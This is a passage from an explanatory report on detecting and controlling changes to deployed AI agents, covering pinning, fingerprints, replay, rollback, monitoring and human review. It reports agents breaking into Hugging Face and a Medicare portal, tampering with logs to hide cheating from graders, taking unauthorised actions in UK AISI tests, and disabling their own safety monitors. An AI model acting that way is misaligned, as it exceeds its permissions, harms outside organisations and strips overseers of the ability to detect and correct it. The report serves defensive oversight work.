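Many operators can't use the most sensitive method because it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. Access can also get worse, as it did in September 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. Border inputs don't need log probabilities, but on two of the 131 endpoints the model's reasoning was hidden, so the researchers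 couldn't see its first token.

Tests of the first token can miss changes that appear only later in an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner. They can also miss faults that affect few requests. Anthropic's routing fault of 2025 affected 0.8% of requests at first, so a test that sends one request an hour would have hit it about once every five days, and the daily average would hardly have changed. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model.

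An operator can't tell from an alarm alone whether the change matters. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues watched, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. An agent might work just as before after a change like that or a routine update to the provider's servers. The operator still has to run the agent on its own tasks to find out, so an endpoint alarm is useful mainly for deciding when those expensive runs are worth paying for.

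The agent may have changed even if there is no alarm. An endpoint test doesn't cover the harness, the tools or the libraries, so it would not have detected the three changes to Claude Code in 2026 or the invoice agent's faulty library.

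## How can updates be checked before they reach a running agent?

Endpoint tests find a change only after the provider has made it. With libraries, prompts and tools, an operator can often examine the new version while the agent still runs the old one. This works only if the new version isn't installed until someone decides to install it. In the invoice example, a background update installed the faulty library overnight without anyone making that decision.

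### Listing the parts that can change

The operator first needs a list of the agent's parts, with the version and maintainer of each. Software teams already keep such lists, called software bills of materials, mainly to find libraries with security holes. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) points out that such a list may include a browser library but won't show whether the agent can send email without approval or keep sensitive information in memory.

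Programs that automatically compile these lists also leave things out. *AgentFlow* (2026) compares several of them with its own tool. One found 3,615 items, most of them models and ordinary software packages, but no prompts, tools or memory. Another found 971 parts, including prompts and tools, but recorded no links between them. Without links, an operator who learns that a tool has changed can't tell which agents use it. For the invoice agent, the list should include the number library and show that the 5,000-euro rule depends on its output.

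### Pinned versions and lock files

Pinning a dependency means fixing it to one exact version until someone chooses to change it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version, so when attackers published malicious versions in March 2026, people and programs downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI, which blocked the files, says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM says 40 minutes. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were unaffected because it pins its dependencies.

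A version number doesn't guarantee that a file stays the same, so operators use a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character changes. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every library, including those that other libraries need, and the installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for recording Python libraries, records only names and versions, so its output isn't a lock file.

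Pinning only the libraries that developers chose themselves achieves little. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated this for 20,000 JavaScript projects. The median GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones. Pinning the direct ones reduced the number of libraries that could update by themselves in small projects. In projects with 498 or more dependencies, it increased that number, because npm may respond to conflicting pins by installing several versions of the same library, each with its own dependencies. This side effect is specific to npm. The paper recommends a shared lock file that covers all dependencies, which 44% of the GitHub projects had.

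Hashes and signatures don't show that a file is safe. According to LiteLLM (2026), the project's own release system built a malicious version, 1.107.0, and published it with a genuine signature on 21 October 2026. An operator with a lock file would have stayed on an earlier, safe version until someone chose to update.

The main objection to pinning is that it also keeps out security fixes. In the simulation by He and colleagues, the average project had 2.70 dependencies with known vulnerabilities when its direct dependencies were pinned and 2.13 when they weren't. But in the simulation, nobody updates a pin for a year, so the extra vulnerabilities come from pinning versions and then forgetting to update them.

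### Waiting a few days

An operator can also wait before accepting a new version, to give others time to find problems. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing library updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Security fixes skip the wait, which removes much of the objection to pinning. These fixes can still change an agent's behaviour, so they need the same tests as other updates.

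Waiting before installing an update can help because people usually discover malicious versions of popular libraries quickly. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which gave attackers a window of less than a week. Many projects wait longer than three days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of the general delays set by early users of Dependabot's waiting period were seven days.

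GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that lies dormant. Waiting can also fail against an active backdoor that nobody notices. The harmful version of postmark-mcp was on npm for about eight days, so a seven-day wait would have ended too early. Waiting helps with accidental faults only if another user encounters and reports them. Users whose suppliers all write "5200.00" would never notice the fault in the invoice agent's library.

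### A fingerprint of the whole configuration

A lock file doesn't cover the agent's prompt, model name, tool list or permissions. The harness can combine these with the installed libraries and calculate a single hash, a configuration fingerprint. At each start, it calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with the one that the operator approved. (AgentAssay's fingerprints are different, since they describe what an agent did.)

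*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) uses a hash of this kind to detect whether, after approval, someone has swapped the model, added a tool that can change data or weakened the prompt. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends checking the prompt's hash at every invocation and suspending the agent if it doesn't match. Innocent changes can also cause a mismatch. In its guidance *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, Amazon's cloud business AWS gives the examples of a safeguard setting that someone changes during an emergency and an experimental setting that nobody reverses.

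A hash can only reveal changes to the data it covers. In July 2025, an update to code outside the prompt file added previously discarded instructions to Grok's input. A hash of the prompt file might not have changed, but a hash of the complete standing instructions, as the model received them, would have. The invoice agent's fingerprint likewise has to be computed from the library files on the computer, because a background update can bypass the lock file.

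Suppose the company calculates the fingerprint that way. When the timer starts the agent, the fingerprint doesn't match. The harness compares the parts one by one, reports that the number library has gone from version 4.1 to 4.2, and stops the agent. The 200 invoices wait until morning. The company now knows what changed, but not whether the change affects referrals, because a harmless update would also have stopped the agent.

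### Tools that need approval again

The harness can also hash each tool's description and ask for approval again if it changes. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that, in March 2026, the programs that connect agents to MCP tools didn't alert users to such changes. According to *ETDI* (2025), these programs often remember an approval by the tool's name and don't check the full definition again. *MCP-DPT* (2026) notes that some scanners, such as MCP-Scan, can pin tool descriptions.

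A tool can change while its description stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had pinned their versions, three of them after the same version was reinstalled.

ProbeID, a program for detecting altered tools, records a tool's responses to a set of test requests when the operator approves it. Later it resends a secret random selection of those requests and compares the new responses with the recorded ones. In an experiment with 16 agent tasks, altered tools corrupted 15 tasks without the check and 9 with it. The agent's measured success was the same in both cases, so a test of task success would not have revealed the harm.

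Two altered tools always passed because none of the test requests triggered the difference. ProbeID would also have missed postmark-mcp's hidden copies if the tool's visible response stayed the same. An operator can hardly send random test requests to a tool that makes real payments.

### Contracts and gates

Once an operator knows that a part has changed, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Chishti and colleagues propose a scheme with three components:

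1. A production contract states what the system must do, in terms that people can measure.
2. A set of tests checks the contract, with a separate group of tests for each kind of risk. The operator runs each test several times.
3. A compatibility gate compares each group's result with its threshold. If any group falls short, the gate blocks the update until someone has reviewed it.

Their example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, including some mandatory ones, produce the correct format every time and commit no security violations. The invoice agent's contract could require it to refer every invoice above 5,000 euros, so large invoices would have their own group and threshold.

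The researchers tried this scheme in a small comparison of seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. They sorted the prompts into three groups, collected the answers by hand from the public website, ran the code automatically where they could and inspected the rest. The website didn't show exact model versions, and the researchers acknowledge that they set the thresholds by intuition. The tests revealed differences between models. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where a prompt asked for Python. But the researchers didn't put a gate in front of a working system, so the trial can't show how well a gate would block bad updates or how often it would block good ones.

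Even a check that requires every run to pass can miss frequent failures if it uses only a few runs. A model that breaks the required format 10% of the time has a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row.

Chance can also let through an update that does nothing useful. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes a financial research agent whose gate accepted an update if one run scored at least one percentage point higher than one run of the old version. Three runs of the unchanged agent met 54, 56 and 61 of 90 criteria, a range of nearly eight percentage points. The cost gate was also flawed because it averaged the relative change for each question. If costs fell by 30% on the 12 cheapest questions and rose by 60% on the three most expensive, the update would pass even though the total bill would rise by 11%.

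### Replaying past work

An operator can run old cases through the new version and compare the results, instead of writing test cases. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "mock replay", in which a new model or prompt receives the tool results from the original run. The replay program then compares the old and new conclusions, without contacting any live system.

Replaying recorded results would hide the fault in the new invoice library, just as the mocked parser did, because the library would never run. *Chronicle* (2026) instead lets developers choose which parts of a recorded run to execute again. The invoice company needs to run the new library and the model, but replace the approval tool with one that only records what the agent tries to do.

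The company replays the 2,000 invoices from the last ten nights. The agent originally referred 200 of them, and with the new library it refers 140. Because both versions processed the same invoices, the company can compare the decisions one by one. Sixty have changed from referral to approval, and all 60 invoices contain an amount like "5.200,00". An employee opens one and sees that the model received 5.2. She finds the fault before any of the new version's decisions can lead to a payment.

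Some decisions could differ by chance, so the company also needs to know how often the old version's own decisions vary between runs. Bhardwaj notes that stored runs of the old version can serve as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs. This is risky if the model is hosted, because the provider may have changed it since those runs.

Replay becomes difficult when the new version takes a step that the old one never took. If the agent now looks up a supplier's address, the recording contains no answer to that request, and the operator has to simulate one or end the comparison there. Replaying old cases also can't test the agent on a format that no supplier has used yet.

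### Models that the operator cannot hold back

All these checks assume that the operator can keep the old version for as long as necessary. With a hosted model, the provider decides how long each version stays available. When it retires one, the operator has to move to another, which may be worse at the operator's task.

*ContractBench* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on 33 tasks with set requirements. The three models share the same initial training and differ only in what OpenAI did afterwards. GPT-5.1 met the requirements less often than GPT-5 and made kinds of errors that GPT-5 had largely stopped making, so operators can't assume that a newer model will be at least as good as the one it replaces.

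Operators can test a successor well before the old model is withdrawn. The system in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) has a separate baseline for each model and runs all its evaluations before any switch between models. Early testing gives the operator time to rewrite the prompt or find another provider, but it can't keep the old model available. An operator can keep a downloadable model indefinitely, but must run it or find a provider that will.

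Pinning a hosted model's name has another weakness. The name can stay the same while the serving software changes, as happened during Anthropic's faults of August 2025. A configuration fingerprint contains only the name, so it wouldn't change either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that providers issue certificates that tie a model's name to a particular version of the endpoint. Without such certificates, the operator has to rely on endpoint tests.

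### Running the new version beside the old one

Unlike replay, which uses past work, shadow mode gives the new version current work. The new version logs what it would do, but only the old version acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after offline tests and before a limited live release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses in medicine, where it lets an organisation assess accuracy without risk to patients.

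Shadow mode works best for single decisions, such as whether to refer an invoice. In a longer task, the new version never receives the results of its own actions. If it would have emailed a supplier and the old version didn't, no reply arrives, and the rest of the comparison is of little use. The operator also has to pay to run two agents.

In a gradual rollout, the new version does a small share of the real work. The customer-support system starts with 1–5% and tracks measures such as the error rate and how often the agent passes a case to a person. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours. These numbers suit busy services but not the invoice agent. At a 5% share, it would process ten invoices a night with the new library, and after two nights there would be a 54% chance that none of the 20 was a large invoice in the affected format.

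During a rollout, the operator must also watch measures such as spending, because checking only for errors and wrong answers can miss a problem. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM prevented Claude Code from reusing processed prompts when it ran through one of Amazon's cloud services. The answers were still correct and no errors appeared, but the customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much per day.

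*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that a trial needs a stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it, and that the new version shouldn't change itself during the trial, because it would then no longer be the version that passed the tests. An agent with memory may change itself every night, so the operator has to freeze the memory or test the agent again. According to the paper, shadow mode or human approval is more suitable than a live trial for agents that modify records.

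### When reviews become a formality

All these controls produce requests that someone must review. People may soon approve them without reading, and experience with ordinary update programs supports this concern. Tanaka and colleagues cite research in which a large share of one program's notifications required attention without a matching benefit. In another study they cite, automated tools accepted 8% of Dependabot's proposed updates. Their own data suggest that people sometimes adopt even the safeguards because a program prompts them to. Of 75 projects that introduced a waiting period purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from a security checker.

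One option is to ask reviewers fewer, clearer questions. A reviewer can easily approve a notice that a number library has a new version, but will find it harder to approve a list of 60 large invoices that the agent would no longer refer for review. If a replay shows no meaningful difference, software can accept a low-risk update automatically. The drawback is that reviewers then see only the problems the replay can find.

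### Rolling back

If a bad update gets through, the operator can restore the last version known to behave acceptably. This requires a saved copy of the whole configuration, including the prompt, settings, tool descriptions and lock file. Restoring only one part can create an untested combination, such as an old prompt with a new model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises testing the rollback before a full release.

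A rollback changes what the agent will do next, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

| What remains after a rollback | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| Emails and payments | Send corrections and ask for the money back |
| Changes to databases | Reverse them one by one, without overwriting later correct entries |
| Notes in the agent's memory | Restore an earlier copy, which also loses useful notes made since |
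| Passwords that malicious code has copied | Replace them |
| A hosted model that the provider has withdrawn | Test and adopt another model |

People rolling back an update can easily overlook the agent's memory. If the new version noted there that a supplier's large invoices need no referral, the restored version will read that note the next night and may act on it.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording the reason for a rollback and any "compensating actions", the separate steps that repair the damage. Suppose the invoice company had none of these checks and the faulty library ran for five nights. Reinstalling the old version would take minutes, but the agent would already have approved 30 large invoices that no person had seen. An employee would have to find and check each one, including those the company had already paid. To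 know which nights to search, she would need a record of which library version the agent used on each run.

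## What can monitoring detect while the agent runs?

A monitor is a program that reads an agent's actions and raises alerts. Like the employee who has to find 30 unchecked invoices from five faulty nights, it depends on records that the harness made at the time. If the harness didn't record the amount that the model received, neither can recover it later.

### What the log has to contain

An entry such as "approved invoice 118" is of little use, because the entry for a misread invoice looks the same as any other. To trace the faulty library, the company needs these items for each run:

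- the time and the task
- the input, which here is the invoice as it arrived, with "5.200,00" on it
- each action the model requested, with its arguments (the values it passed to the tool)
- the result the tool returned, which here is 5.2
- whether the harness carried out the request, refused it or waited for a person, and who that person was
- the versions in force, including the model's name, the harness, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the permissions and every installed library

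A configuration fingerprint records the versions compactly, as long as the company keeps a copy of the configuration behind each fingerprint. The employee can then list every run that used version 4.2 of the number library. If the agent has a memory, she also needs a copy of its notes from the start of each run.

The result a tool returns can omit some of what the tool did. A tool like postmark-mcp, for example, can secretly copy emails and leave the copies out of its result. For actions with serious consequences, the company therefore also needs records from outside the agent, such as the bank's list of payments or the mail server's list of outgoing messages.

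Complete logs contain personal data and sometimes passwords, so the company has to protect them and decide how long to keep them. If it stores only one run in ten, it can still estimate the share of invoices that the agent refers, but if a single run out of 10,000 goes badly wrong, there is a 90% chance that the sample will miss it.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own log. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, none of the observed attempts altered the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors use.

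### Fixed rules on single actions

The simplest monitor compares each action with a list of rules. It might raise an alert whenever the agent emails an address outside the company, deletes a file or edits a supplier's bank details. The monitor can check the rules before a tool runs, so it can also block the action. Detection then takes a fraction of a second, and the blocked action does no damage.

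Rules work well when a behaviour change leads to an action that the agent should never take. If an update makes the invoice agent start editing bank details, a rule against such edits flags the first attempt. The company doesn't have to know how the agent usually behaves or wait for more cases.

OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems. These apply the same idea to decoys, such as a password that no real task requires, so any use of one deserves attention. Such alerts should produce very few false alarms, but they work only if the agent happens to use a decoy.

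A rule that checks single actions can't catch a harmful combination of permitted ones. For example, the invoice agent is allowed to read emails from strangers and to correct suppliers' records. If it changes a record because a stranger asked it to, both actions are still permitted. These rules also miss the agent's omissions. If it stops referring large invoices, there is no referral for a rule to check.

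An update can also cause a rule to miss an action it used to catch. Suppose the rule about outside addresses applies only to a tool called `send_email`, and the supplier of the tool server adds another called `send_message`. The agent can now send the same email through the new tool without triggering an alert, even though the rule hasn't changed.

### Comparison with a baseline

Some behaviour changes consist entirely of permitted actions, as when a more agreeable model approves more spending requests. A monitor can detect such changes by measuring behaviour over many runs and comparing the results with a baseline, the record of accepted behaviour. Useful measures include the share of invoices referred, the number of tool calls per run, the cost of each run and the share of runs that end with an empty message.

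How quickly monitoring detects a change depends on the size of the change and how much work the agent does. The statistical tests described earlier need about four nights to detect the faulty library from the referral rate for all invoices, or about one night if the company counts only large invoices. A big change in cost, such as the one LiteLLM caused in July 2026, shows up sooner in a simple daily total. An agent that does one large job a week may not complete enough jobs between two updates for any comparison.

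A monitor can also miss a gradual change if its baseline moves with the data. Suppose referrals fall by a tenth of a percentage point each week, and the monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four. The gap never exceeds about a quarter of a point, which is too small to raise an alert, yet after 30 weeks referrals have fallen from 10% to 7%. A fixed baseline would reveal the decline, but it becomes outdated as the work changes, for example when orders grow in December, so someone has to update it from time to time. That person should first check why the numbers have moved, or the new baseline will include any fault that caused the change.

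If the log records versions, the monitor can compare the runs just before an update with those just after it. Seasonal changes distort this comparison less, because both groups come from nearly the same period. If the numbers differ, the update is the first possible cause for the company to check.

Baseline comparisons are poor at detecting rare events, because one disastrous run in 10,000 hardly changes an average. The comparisons also depend on counting the right thing. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion. It found that the overall rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed roughly constant during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that counted every unauthorised message equally would have missed that rise.

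### An AI model that reads trajectories

OpenAI used AI models to read the agents' trajectories and separate the serious messages from the trivial ones. Such a monitor receives the record of a run and instructions about what to look for, and returns a judgement, often with a severity level. OpenAI's monitors examine the agent's tool use and any available reasoning for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards.

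Because such a monitor reads the steps together, it can connect the stranger's email with the changed bank details. It can also flag an action that nobody thought to forbid. These abilities make it the most promising of the three kinds of monitor for detecting unfamiliar behaviour. However, it costs more to run than a rule or a count, and its judgements can vary between readings.

Some AI monitors check an action before the agent takes it. In Codex's optional auto-review mode, a second model examines any tool request that needs elevated permissions and can block it or have the user confirm it. Other monitors read the trajectory afterwards, when they have more context but some of the damage may already be done.

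In March 2026 OpenAI described using a system of the second type to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The system reviewed the agents' work within 30 minutes. Over five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day. By July, OpenAI was monitoring a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents and many of the training runs for its most advanced models.

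People can investigate seven alerts a day. But the alert count doesn't show how many bad runs the monitor missed, because a bad run that wasn't flagged looks like a good one until somebody reads it. Someone would have to read a random sample of unflagged runs to estimate how many were missed, and if bad runs are very rare, even a large sample may contain none.

The intrusion at Hugging Face provided a different kind of test, because OpenAI knew which runs were bad. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recording OpenAI tried. The company also says the trajectory monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising that behaviour, so the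 monitors may do less well on the next incident. Tests on recordings of bad runs also can't measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm on good ones.

An AI monitor can make the same kinds of mistake as a person who reads one run at a time. If it receives only the number 5.2 and the decision to approve, it can't detect that "5.200,00" on the invoice was misread, though it may catch the error if it also receives the original invoice. Even a careful reading of each run wouldn't reveal that an agent now approves slightly too many spending requests.

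The monitor also can't check what it has no access to, such as a tool's hidden actions or the encrypted parts of a Codex conversation. And if the same hosted model serves as both agent and monitor, a single update by the provider can change both at once.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, and one of them is bad. The company's monitor flags 99% of bad runs (its sensitivity) and mistakenly flags 1% of good ones. On an average day, it produces about 100 false alerts and one true one.

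The general formula for the probability that a flagged run is really bad is

P(bad | alert) = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false alarm rate and *b* is the base rate, the share of all runs that are bad. With *s* = 0.99, *f* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.0001, the probability is slightly under 1%. An employee who spent ten minutes on each alert would need nearly 17 hours a day to find the one bad run.

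Raising the sensitivity to 100% would make almost no difference. To make half of the alerts true, the company has to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%, which is the same as the base rate. OpenAI's monitor must have had a similarly low false alarm rate for its moderate alerts, because at 1%, tens of millions of trajectories would have produced hundreds of thousands of false alerts, not 1,000. The usual way to get so few alerts is to set a stricter threshold, which also lets more bad runs through.

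A second monitor can reduce the number of false alerts. If it has the same error rates as the first and checks only the runs that the first one flagged, about one false alert remains for each true one, assuming that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two copies of the same model that read the same log will often be wrong about the same runs, in which case the second copy removes few of the false alerts.

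Monitoring works much better for detecting lasting behaviour changes. Suppose a faulty update makes 3% of runs go wrong, the same proportion as the six misread invoices in 200. The monitor now flags 297 of the 300 bad runs each day, along with 97 good ones, so about three quarters of its alerts are correct. The daily number of alerts also rises from about 101 to 394, which is noticeable before anyone opens one.

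If the runs are independent, the normal daily total varies by about ten alerts either way, so an extra 30 would stand out. A monitor that is almost useless for finding one bad run in 10,000 could therefore reveal, within a day, an update that spoils about 0.3% of runs. This only works if the company tracks the number of alerts as well as investigating each one, and if the monitor can recognise the fault.

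### How long detection took in 2026

Three incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long it took people to discover that agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or testing. Nobody has shown that an update caused any of these incidents, so they are evidence only about the speed of detection.

| Incident | Unauthorised actions | When the agents' operator noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
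| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, with the connection to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Security alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Later review of old runs |
| UK AI Security Institute test | 25–28 July | 28 July | General security alert |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. A security tool raised the alert of 19 July because of unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, where agents had also been active, not because of the intrusion. If the agents had stayed off those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to link its agents to the intrusion.

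The delay of eight or nine days counts only from the intrusion, but there were alerts before then. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Another alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI closed off some of the agents' access and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents hadn't yet understood the significance of the messages between agents.

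In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. This happened at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, speaking in New York, gave the date as 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. It was still 18 June in New York when the agent gained access.

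OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company might never have found it without that review. Investigators can find an event in old logs long after it happens, but only if the logs still exist and someone has a reason to look.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found out even later. OpenAI emailed it on 10 September, and the agency's security staff saw the message on 11 September during a daily check of a public inbox, so the agency's detection delay was 12 weeks. Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of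 the response.

The UK AI Security Institute had by far the shortest delay. Its *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and they had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

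That hour is counted from the alert, but the first unauthorised actions date from 25 July, so the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed. The institute acknowledges that a monitor built to watch the evaluation live could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. After the alert, it used automated scans and expert readers to search the records of all 122 runs, and compiled a list of 19 actions.

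General security tools, which monitor computers and networks for suspicious activity, raised the alarm in two of the three cases here. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the 2026 incidents on a lack of monitoring, which is slightly too sweeping given those alarms. But OpenAI already had AI monitors that read trajectories and hadn't switched them on for the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The AI Security Institute is introducing live monitoring of its evaluations.

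Three incidents are too few to establish a typical delay, and the table includes only incidents that somebody discovered. Any unauthorised action from June that nobody has found yet would already have a longer delay than those in the table. The AI Security Institute is now checking its past evaluations for unauthorised actions that it missed.

### Monitors that stop working

A monitor can stop working without the operator noticing. An update can change its rules, thresholds, log format or alert addresses, or the hosted model that some monitors depend on. Suppose a new version of the harness renames the log's "amount" field to "total". A rule that alerts on amounts above 5,000 euros now finds no amounts, so it raises no alerts. The employee who relies on those alerts can't tell this from a night when no amount exceeded 5,000 euros.

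A count can catch this failure. If the agent processed 200 invoices, the monitor should report finding 200 amounts. But a count won't show whether alerts still reach anyone, so the company also needs regular test alerts. Every morning, it could add a fictitious approval of a 9,999-euro invoice to the log and confirm that an alert arrives on the employee's phone. The test has to cover the whole route from the log to the phone, because any part of it can fail. With a daily test, a broken route can go unnoticed for about a day at most. The company must also make sure that nothing can pay the fictitious invoice.

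Test cases can also give a rough idea of a monitor's sensitivity. If people plant 50 different faults and the monitor catches them all, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 6%. But that limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. People can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and the monitor may do worse on the rest.

OpenAI is introducing automated programs that regularly test whether its security controls work as intended. Checking them once isn't enough, according to its technical report, because gaps can appear through human error or when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks.

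An agent may be able to interfere with its monitor if its permissions allow it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The operator should therefore run the monitor under a separate account that the agent can't use, and have a person approve any change to the monitor's settings. Overlapping controls are safer than a single one if the same failure can't disable them all.

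A separate account doesn't help if the monitor repeats the agent's mistake. Suppose the invoice company adds a rule that raises an alert whenever the agent approves an invoice above 5,000 euros, and the programmer writes it using the number library already on the computer. After the faulty update, the monitor also converts "5.200,00" to 5.2, so it raises no alert on any of the five nights. It still passes its daily test because the fictitious invoice gives the amount as "9999.00", which the new version of the library handles correctly.

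Another check compares the bank's record of payments with the list of invoices that the agent referred. The bank records the payment of 5,200 euros as 520,000 cents, so there is no separator to misread. The check finds no referral for that payment and raises an alert. If the company pays the morning after approval, the employee learns of the fault after one night and has six invoices to trace instead of 30.

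If the company waits 30 days to pay its suppliers, the alert also comes 30 days late. The company could avoid this delay by running the same comparison on the purchasing system's list of payments due, which also has the correct amounts. The employee would then get the alert on the first morning, before any money left the account.

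## What can people do when they are not watching continuously?

An alert on the first morning helps the invoice company only if the employee understands it and has the authority to stop the agent. Companies often call someone in her role "the human in the loop", a person who at some point approves, watches or checks the agent's work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that this person often lacks the means to do the job.

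### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh observed a team in a biology laboratory that was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary lab work in a way that scientists would accept. The team set the agents tasks, ran them, and then examined the outputs and logs instead of watching continuously, much as the operator of an unattended agent would.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The lab's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The team at first counted the run as a success because the agent's figures were within the permitted margin. When they reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, but using another fly could have given a wrong result.

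An audit after the run caught this error, but audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. Monitoring during the run involves just as much information, and the person also has to keep up with the agent. Steering the agent beforehand requires people to foresee what might go wrong. The lab's researchers debated how much of the method to put in the prompt, because the agent would have to guess if they included too little, but including too much would mean doing most of the work themselves.

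The study identifies four components of effective oversight. For the employee at the invoice company, they would be:

- knowledge of how the agent tends to fail, for example that it may misread an unfamiliar number format
- observation of what it did, including the amount that reached the model
- control over what it may do, such as which accounts it can pay
- intervention early enough to prevent or limit the damage

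Passi and Singh found that agent makers mostly provide ways to intervene and sometimes to control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The person who clicks the prompt may still be blamed for a failure they had no real chance of preventing. Passi and Singh call such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

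People don't necessarily need more data to spot a problem. The lab's lead researcher checked one analysis with a simple plot of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can look normal even if every label is off by one video frame. A similar aid for the invoice agent would show the amount the model received next to a picture of the invoice.

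The study describes a few cases in detail. It does not measure how common such failures are or test whether its recommendations prevent them.

### Why people miss faults

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog essay, summarises two of the best-known experiments on attention. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a display for rare signals, and their accuracy fell steeply within the first half hour. In a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in 1999, people with an automated warning aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, compared with 3% for people without the aid. Psychologists call this excessive trust in machines "automation bias".

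Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for similar lapses in people working with a coding agent. Each of 36 participants had the agent write six short programs. Two were correct, two had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and two had a fault that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that a program could pass the checks and still be incorrect.

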